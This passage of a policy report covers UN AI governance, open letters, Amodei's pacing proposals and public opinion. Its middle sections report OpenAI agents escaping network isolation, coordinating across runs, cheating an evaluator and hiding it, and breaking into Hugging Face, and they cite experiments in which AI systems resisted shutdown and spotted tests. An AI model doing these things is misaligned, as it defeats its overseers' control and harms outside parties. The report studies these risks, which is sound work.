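The advisory body's members said they had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared extinction, and for the second group they cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They did not know which future was more likely, so they concentrated on nearer-term opportunities and risks. Knowing how hard it is to build a large international institution, they instead proposed seven lighter measures, including the scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

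The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence thought, however, that states might need an institution that could monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious. The case against an agency in 2024 was therefore partly a judgement about timing.

The advisory body's best argument for acting through the UN was that existing AI initiatives left many countries unrepresented. It looked at seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The International AI Safety Report already existed in interim form, but countries without a seat on its advisory panel had little reason to regard the report as their own.

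### Forty scientists who may not recommend anything

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The advisory body had suggested a dialogue twice a year. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027.

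The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Russell is not a member. The panel covers only non-military AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to separate talks.

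Governments have less control over this panel than over the UN's climate panel, because nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. In return, the panel cannot recommend policies. Bengio defended this rule when the panel presented its first report on 1 July. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and interfere with providing scientific evidence. Ressa said the rule made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

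At the press conference, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio, who had urged governments in *Science* two years earlier to license exceptionally capable systems, replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

### What the July report says about control

The members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes several claims about control:

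- People lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.
- Science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.
- In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.
- Leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results that favour their own continued operation.
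- Interactions between several agents may create new risks.

The last of these looks prescient. Within weeks, the world learned that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into another company.

The third and fourth claims are close to Russell's argument, since they describe systems that avoid shutdown and deceive the people testing them. The executive summary doesn't explain why a system would do this, but it defines an AI agent as a system that plans and acts to achieve goals. A reader who already knows Russell's argument can infer the reason from that definition.

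In his most widely reported remark, Bengio said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). This was more cautious than it sounded, because hardly any technology comes with such a guarantee. The lack of a guarantee that AI will not cause such harm on its own is more worrying, because it means that developers are building autonomous systems before anyone has a dependable way to control them.

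Loss of control is one of many subjects in the panel's summary, much of which covers abusive images of children, chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, disinformation, jobs, and the concentration of power. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most other countries depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit, so they also rely on a few foreign companies to keep those systems under control.

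Ressa told reporters that the report was the "floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. This slightly overstates their agreement. According to the report's disclaimer, the members broadly agree with its findings but don't have to endorse every point. Ressa also said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, which makes it less likely that one or two worried members wrote the warnings about control by themselves.

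### Deciding before the evidence is complete

The panel also describes the "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. The earlier report warned against acting too early as well as too late, but the panel's executive summary mentions only the risk of waiting for good evidence until it is too late to use it.

A minister who read only this version would probably conclude that the science favoured early action. Guterres drew that conclusion at the launch and told governments "do not wait", as UN News' *'The science is here'* reported. He could say so because he is a political leader, not a panel member. In practice, the scientists describe the problem in a way that makes delay look dangerous, and the Secretary-General recommends acting early.

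The argument for early action is reasonable, but it does not help a government choose between measures such as a licensing law, a testing institute and a moratorium, because it supports them all equally well. Most of the disagreement in Washington and London has been over that choice.

### Who defines the objective?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the report for leaving people out of its account of AI and compares its definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it replaced these words with "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU's AI Act did the same. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

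Salvaggio worries that a definition without designers makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. On Russell's account, the first of these changes was an improvement, because a language model may have objectives that no person defined. The second is harder to defend from either point of view, because someone who wants to hold companies accountable needs to know who chose the objective, and someone who fears loss of control needs to know what it is.

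### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes how AI agents behaved while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

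About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigators examined, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. METR, which investigated independently, found about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Press reports generally said the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR thought they seemed more interested in finding out how the scoring worked.

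OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found, and attributes most of it to a research model it had never released.

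Russell explained self-preservation as a means to a goal in 2016, but as an instinct copied from people in 2026. dpa-AFX reported that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group, which fits the earlier explanation better. However, a single episode cannot show which explanation is right, especially since the agents were copying a great deal of human teamwork from their training text.

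### The panel's three conditions

The panel published its brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

This definition is closer to the one in the European code of practice than to the one in the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio leads the work on both that report and the panel's brief. Unlike the report's 2026 edition, the panel does not require that control be impossible or extremely costly to regain. Read literally, its definition means that OpenAI lost control of its agents for as long as it could not reliably constrain them, even though people eventually stopped them. The panel itself says only that the risk factors for loss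 of control occurred together.

Bengio named three: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. They closely match the three requirements in the International AI Safety Report, which came out seven months earlier. All three were present in OpenAI's tests:

- **Goal.** The agents set out to cheat on an evaluation, which nobody had asked them to do.
- **Capability.** They could find weaknesses in real computer systems and coordinate with one another.
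- **Environment.** OpenAI's safeguards failed in several places at once, including network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and response.

If an AI system needs all three to escape control, removing any one of them prevents it. The environment is the easiest to change. The panel partly agrees, and calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" of the incident. But it considers the agents' goals more serious, because better isolation does not change them, and future agents may understand the isolation well enough to plan around it.

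### Why a better planner can be a worse problem

The brief also contains a version of Russell's claim that greater capability makes an error in the objective worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage. Developers can often fix wrong answers that come from a lack of knowledge by making the system more competent, but when a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, more competence "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior".

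Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the scoring program accepts a forged solution as readily as a real one. A weak agent solves 20 tasks honestly and doesn't know how to forge the rest, so it scores 20. A stronger agent solves 40 honestly and forges the other 60, so it scores 100. Anyone looking only at the score would think the stronger agent was a great success, and if the developer uses the score as a reward in training, the next agent will probably forge more.

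Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *reward tampering*, a system interferes with the scoring process itself. The panel uses both ideas to explain how training can produce misaligned goals. It also describes the escape from the test environment as an intermediate goal that the agents pursued because it helped them cheat. Omohundro and Russell apply the same reasoning to money, computing power and staying switched on.

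The brief therefore comes about as close to the control argument as the British discussion paper did in 2023, and it draws on a real case. The main difference from Russell's original version is that the bad objective, cheating, emerged from training and was not written down by anyone.

The panel draws only limited conclusions from one case. It does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood or timing. It also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. People stopped the agents in 2026, but the panel considers this little evidence of whether they could stop more capable ones.

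That seems right, though the same reasoning limits the warning. An incident that ended with people in control can prove that agents will pursue goals nobody gave them. But because OpenAI's defences were poor, it can't show that they would win against a company trying hard to contain them.

### Options that sounded like recommendations

The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and other fields as possible options for governments. It pointed out that failures can spread across borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Both points support international incident reporting, though the panel left governments to draw that conclusion.

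The distinction was lost the same day. Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service reported that the panel had "called" for safeguards to change, and Global Issues reproduced its headline, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel had suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a matter of corporate governance.

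Journalists often leave out qualifiers, but doing so matters more than usual here because the panel's claim to independence depends on not giving policy advice. Governments that dislike its findings may judge it by the headlines.

### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They think this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and draws attention away from liability, which courts already know how to apply. They also question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief, and criticise the panel as opaque. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, served on the 2024 advisory body.

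The charge is partly unfair. The panel said plainly that basic security practices had been overlooked, and its brief lists the security layers that failed. But it described the agents' goals as the "more insidious and grave" concern, so the critics are right about its emphasis. They also have a point about remedies. The press release mentions incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but not liability, which Hawley in Washington and Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton want.

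OpenAI's admission that its models used misaligned strategies supports the panel's diagnosis. But it also presents the models as responsible for what happened, which is what Tucker and colleagues object to.

If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, Hugging Face would have been safe, so the critics are right about what caused the damage. But the agents would still have tried to cheat, which was a second problem, as the panel says. How much that problem matters depends on whether isolation will keep working as agents improve, and neither side can yet show whether it will. In the meantime, a company can be liable for an agent whose goals it did not choose, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite.

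### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the UN's advisers treated loss of control as a minor or distant worry. Two years later it was the subject of the scientific panel's first brief. The panel would not have written a brief of this kind without the break-in.

The panel released its July report before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and the report's data ran only to May, so the incident does not explain the report. Its evidence about control came largely from laboratory experiments, most of them done after the advisory body wrote. China's president, Xi Jinping, had also told a conference that AI needed to be kept from evading human control, the week before the press coverage collected in *AI models' loss of human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*.

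Who sat on each body probably mattered too. Bengio was not on the advisory body, but he co-chairs the panel, which uses the phrase "evidence dilemma" and a version of the three conditions from his earlier report. His work also reached the UN by other routes. A policy brief from the United Nations University quotes the UN's Scientific Advisory Board as warning that AI deception can lead to loss of control, and the brief's reading list includes two of Bengio's publications and one by Stix.

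But one worried member cannot determine what a 40-person panel writes. The advisory body concentrated on other things even though some of its members took extinction seriously, among them the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had both signed the 2023 statement. The two groups also had different jobs, since the advisory body was designing institutions and had to consider what states would accept, while the panel was assessing evidence.

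Advocacy is the weakest of the three explanations. The advisory body cited the extinction statement but was not persuaded to recommend an agency. By 2026 the panel had evidence that the advisory body had lacked, first from the experiments and then from a real incident. Advocacy may have had a slower effect by making it natural for the General Assembly to appoint someone like Bengio, but his standing as one of the world's most cited computer scientists would have been reason enough.

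Russell's role is hard to determine. He belonged to neither group, and his name appears in neither the executive summary of the July report nor the press release for the September brief. Such documents rarely name academics, so the omission proves little. Bengio credited no one in particular when he remarked that "researchers have long warned" of the three conditions. The panel uses much of Russell's reasoning but could have found it in many other sources.

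### How governments responded

Governments at the July Dialogue in Geneva had the preliminary report but could not address the break-in, which OpenAI disclosed only later that month. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, about eight months after the panel published its brief. That is a long time given the central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

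On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the General Assembly, initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The countries said that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body, dpa-AFX reported. Guterres welcomed the declaration and drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

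This is much like the agency that the advisory body had put off in 2024. Its members had said the case for one might become stronger if the risks grew more serious, and these governments apparently think it has. But 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's membership, and their declaration does not create an institution. Verification would require access to the models, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading ones.

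On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed it, and Bengio attended. The two executives run the companies whose agents had got out of their test environments, so they had direct knowledge of the danger, but they also stood to lose from strict rules.

Of the UN bodies discussed here, only the Security Council can impose binding obligations on states, and the United States and China can each veto anything it proposes. Two days after the meeting, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced their own channel for communicating about AI incidents. The advisory body had wanted states to share such information at the UN, so that the other 191 members could also receive it.

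## Open letters, the media and public opinion

Between March 2023 and July 2026, AI researchers and campaigners published five widely reported appeals about the dangers of advanced AI. Russell signed the first four, and everyone who signed the fifth worked for an AI company. The last column of the table lists later events, which the appeals did not necessarily cause.

| Appeal | Request | Signatories | What followed |
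|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810, including Russell | No general pause; members of the European Parliament promised rules for powerful AI |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Russell, Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The European Commission's president read it to the Parliament; UN advisers cited it |
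| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | A general declaration on human control by 22 countries in September 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 134,000, including Russell | A House of Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026 |
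| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for developing the means to control the pace of AI | 1,134 company employees at launch | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic; Amodei's three-step plan |

### From a pause to a managed pace

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories would not pause voluntarily. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, so that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter cites *Human Compatible*.

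The laboratories did not pause. On the day Russell testified to the Senate that July, the institute's executive director asked Congress to give the federal government the legal and technical means to impose a pause. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, also asked for licences and "clear red lines". Congress has passed none of these measures.

The one-sentence extinction statement ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement proposed no policy, so an executive could sign it without agreeing to do anything differently.

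Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI was most directly involved in the red lines campaign, which it organised with two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign's website lists the center's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an organiser, but the two lead organisers come from the other groups. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the call at the General Assembly.

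Russell had given the US Senate specific red lines in 2023, and the scientists who met in Beijing had agreed on five. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. Leaving the red lines undefined probably made the call easier to sign, but it also postponed the hardest part of the work, with only 15 months left before the deadline.

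Several legislators who work on AI law signed the call, including Scott Wiener in California, Brando Benifei in the European Parliament and Lord Clement-Jones in London. Their signatures show that they shared the campaign's concerns, but it can't have prompted Wiener to write SB 1047 or Benifei to help negotiate the AI Act, because both did so before it existed.

A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published a stricter demand (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), they included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist;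 Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One of them wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could be lifted, once scientists agree and the public approves. But nobody has the job of deciding when those conditions are met, so in practice it could last indefinitely. Requiring public approval also goes beyond his argument about control, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe.

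The fifth appeal came from inside the industry on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei signed it, as did staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the number of signatories had risen to 1,224 by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text.

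The employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A signatory could want the ability to slow AI development without believing that it should be slowed yet.

AI labs had a good reason to turn to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each still does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing wins customers from a rival that slows down and avoids losing them to one that races. Both therefore race, although neither wanted that result. An enforceable rule for both companies would solve this, provided that someone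 could check whether they obeyed.

The federal government had already held back individual AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. But the employees wanted a way to control the speed of the whole field.

The requests depended at least as much on who made them as on when. Campaigners and academics wanted prohibitions, while employees of the companies wanted the means to regulate their own speed. Later requests were not always milder. The superintelligence statement has no end date, which makes it stricter than the six-month pause.

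### Amodei's slower pace and Russell's barrier

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic went further than the employees' letter and said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the break-in, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

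His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
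3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention to how anyone would verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive or act independently, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research. But the pause letter had proposed using the six months to write safety rules and arrange for independent experts to audit them. The outside evaluators in his first step do similar work, and companies could have started preparing for them three years earlier.

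Russell welcomed the essay but objected to treating the problem as one of speed. In an interview with NDTV, he compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that developers could cross only after demonstrating that their systems had the necessary safety properties. He had put the same principle to the Senate in December 2023.

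Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers are three years away from a system that could escape control, and that researchers need five years to learn how to make it safe. Halving the speed of development would give the researchers six years, which is enough. If they needed ten years, six would be too few. Russell's barrier would stay in place for as long as the research took. If no convincing demonstration of safety were possible, the barrier would be permanent, and the world would lose whatever benefits the system might have brought.

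Russell spoke of conditions for *releasing* a system, but these would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which escaped during training and testing. Later in the interview he asked for guarantees that nobody could build an uncontrollable system, "let alone" deploy it. That requirement would have to apply before training, when developers have no finished system to test.

Russell told NDTV that a barrier was "really what [Amodei is] asking for", but this goes further than Amodei's proposal. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety. However, he says that pacing does not mean halting training, and the three steps he lists let evaluators report a problem but do not give them the power to stop a release.

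In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and control of the overall pace. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei thus assumes that AI can be built safely unless shown otherwise, while Russell wants developers to show that it can before they proceed.

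In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who wants more caution, objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks very small. The critic accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also thinks that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it.

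### Are the warnings hype?

When a company warns that its product could end the world, it also advertises how powerful the product is, but Russell rejects advertising as the explanation for such warnings. He told NDTV that Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed and when Altman had no financial reason to do so. In 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, Turing expected machines to take control. Russell also pointed to the more than 1,000 employees who had signed the July letter.

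Turing's example is the strongest of the three because it shows that the argument did not begin as marketing. Altman's case is less clear, since he helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. The employees' signatures are good evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies, though many signatories presumably own shares in them. Russell's examples make it hard to believe that the warnings are simply lies, but people can still benefit from giving warnings they believe.

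Warnings of extinction can also work against companies' interests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 paper by the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, notes that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. If warning of extinction were obviously good for business, one would expect Meta and the chip maker Nvidia to join in, but the heads of both resisted Amodei's call.

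A better version of the objection concerns what companies might gain from the remedy. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, accepts that Anthropic's warning deserves serious attention but worries that it could become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

Amodei's proposals give some grounds for this. He wants to combine a slower pace with tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger measures against copying American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Brussels Times' opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the Americans were ahead. China's foreign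 ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap between them might not close as quickly as people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. This estimate supports those who want the United States to regulate without waiting for China. It also means that a leading American company could ask for a slowdown and still expect to lead.

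When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had confidentially filed a draft registration with US regulators, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A warning that the industry is moving dangerously fast could deter investors or persuade them that Anthropic is the responsible choice, so the timing proves little about his motives.

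The design of the rules matters more than anyone's motives. Resident evaluators and lengthy safety tests take a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a new competitor's, so even well-founded rules could protect the companies that asked for them. An agreement among competitors to limit their own speed carries a similar danger. Russell's barrier would not avoid the problem entirely, because proving safety would also be expensive, but an independent regulator would be less likely than the leading companies to set a standard that only those companies could meet.

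### Do they distract from present harms?

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing bias. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation;
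- it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than the warnings, and point out that more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They also note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047.

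They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, money spent on removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent extinction. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the five appeals. Readers can check their reasoning, but the question needs evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

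The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

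Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI to divide among its risks.

However, the experiments measured how a few headlines affected individuals' opinions, and could not test how years of warnings have affected the priorities of governments, newspapers or funders. A participant can report being very concerned about every risk on a questionnaire, but a legislature can pass only a limited number of bills.

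Official texts give mixed evidence on whether concern about loss of control has drawn attention away from present harms. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the second International AI Safety Report both gave more space to loss of control, and less to present harms, than the texts that preceded them. The US state committees on AI were far more interested in bias than in loss of control. Attention has probably shifted somewhat in documents about the most capable models, but there is little sign of this in AI policy as a whole.

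The pause letter raised propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control of civilisation, and it cited a paper that Gebru co-wrote. The extinction statement mentioned no present harm, so the objection applies to it much more strongly.

### What the public hears and what it wants

Most people learned about these appeals from news reports, which often simplified them. The employees had asked for the means to control AI's pace, but CNN's headline was *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some outlets also misreported the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express called it an "experiment" and Outlook India described it as a joint project between the two companies, so their readers might reasonably have thought Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

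Polls in the United States show strong support for regulation, but the results depend on the question. The poll that deals most directly with Russell's concern came from the Future of Life Institute, which released it with the superintelligence statement. In that poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The exact wording of the questions matters because the institute was campaigning for the policy it asked about, but Hardin's press release only summarises the answers.

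The institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited the poll to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure appears to be the share who did not support the status quo, which could include people with no opinion. The 64% who wanted to wait for scientific agreement are a better measure of support for the statement, and still a clear majority.

Independent pollsters have asked about regulation more often than about loss of control. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. That year, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and developing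 AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. In that poll, 80% chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development.

The Gallup question is useful because it includes a trade-off, although it does not specify how large. It also combines safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords could have chosen the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. Neither poll shows how many people think that AI might escape human control.

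Lawmakers may feel little pressure to regulate AI even when a large majority of the public supports it. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and someone who favours strict rules on AI may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. A senator also can't tell from support for "regulation" whether voters want licensing, audits or liability. A politician can satisfy a general wish for action with a weak law or a voluntary accord.

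Opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, has been more effective than concern about loss of control. The Brussels Times cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building them, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. People could see the building site and blamed technology companies for their electricity bills, and local authorities could often refuse permission. People worried about loss of control have no such site to oppose or local decision to influence.

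President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Mint reported that in November 2026 Russell described "a substantial attempt underway to forestall regulation" in the United States. He had told NDTV that companies were in effect asking governments to stop them from killing everyone, and that governments were responding by offering tax breaks and data centres.

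## Research on whether expert advocacy changes regulation

Experts can change what legislators read, and in at least one experiment they changed which bills legislators put their names to. The evidence that experts have changed AI law is much weaker. The most careful causal studies measure small outcomes, such as clicks and meetings. Accounts of big decisions, such as Britain's choice to host an AI summit, rely mostly on the judgement of people who took part or later studied the record.

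### Why influence is hard to show

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* credits safety advocates' repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak for both the Bletchley summit and Britain's AI Safety Institute. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also met Sunak, in May 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that they warned him of a severe risk to human existence and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. A House of Lords committee had raised the idea of a summit in 2018, and ChatGPT had come out six months before the meeting. Measuring the effect of independent scientists would require separating it from the effects of the three companies' same warning and of ChatGPT, which had drawn governments' attention to AI.

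Policies that followed experts' warnings were not necessarily caused by them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a progression from experts' alarm in 2023 to a network of government safety institutes, and takes it as a sign that the fear of losing control is "a concrete driver of state policy". The institutes did follow the alarm, but the sequence would look much the same if ChatGPT had caused both.

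Researchers' warnings continued in 2025, but governments lost interest. At the Paris summit that February, US vice president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety, according to Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French organisers left any follow-up off the programme, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The warnings had more evidence behind them in 2025 than in earlier years, which suggests that warnings alone are not enough to move governments.

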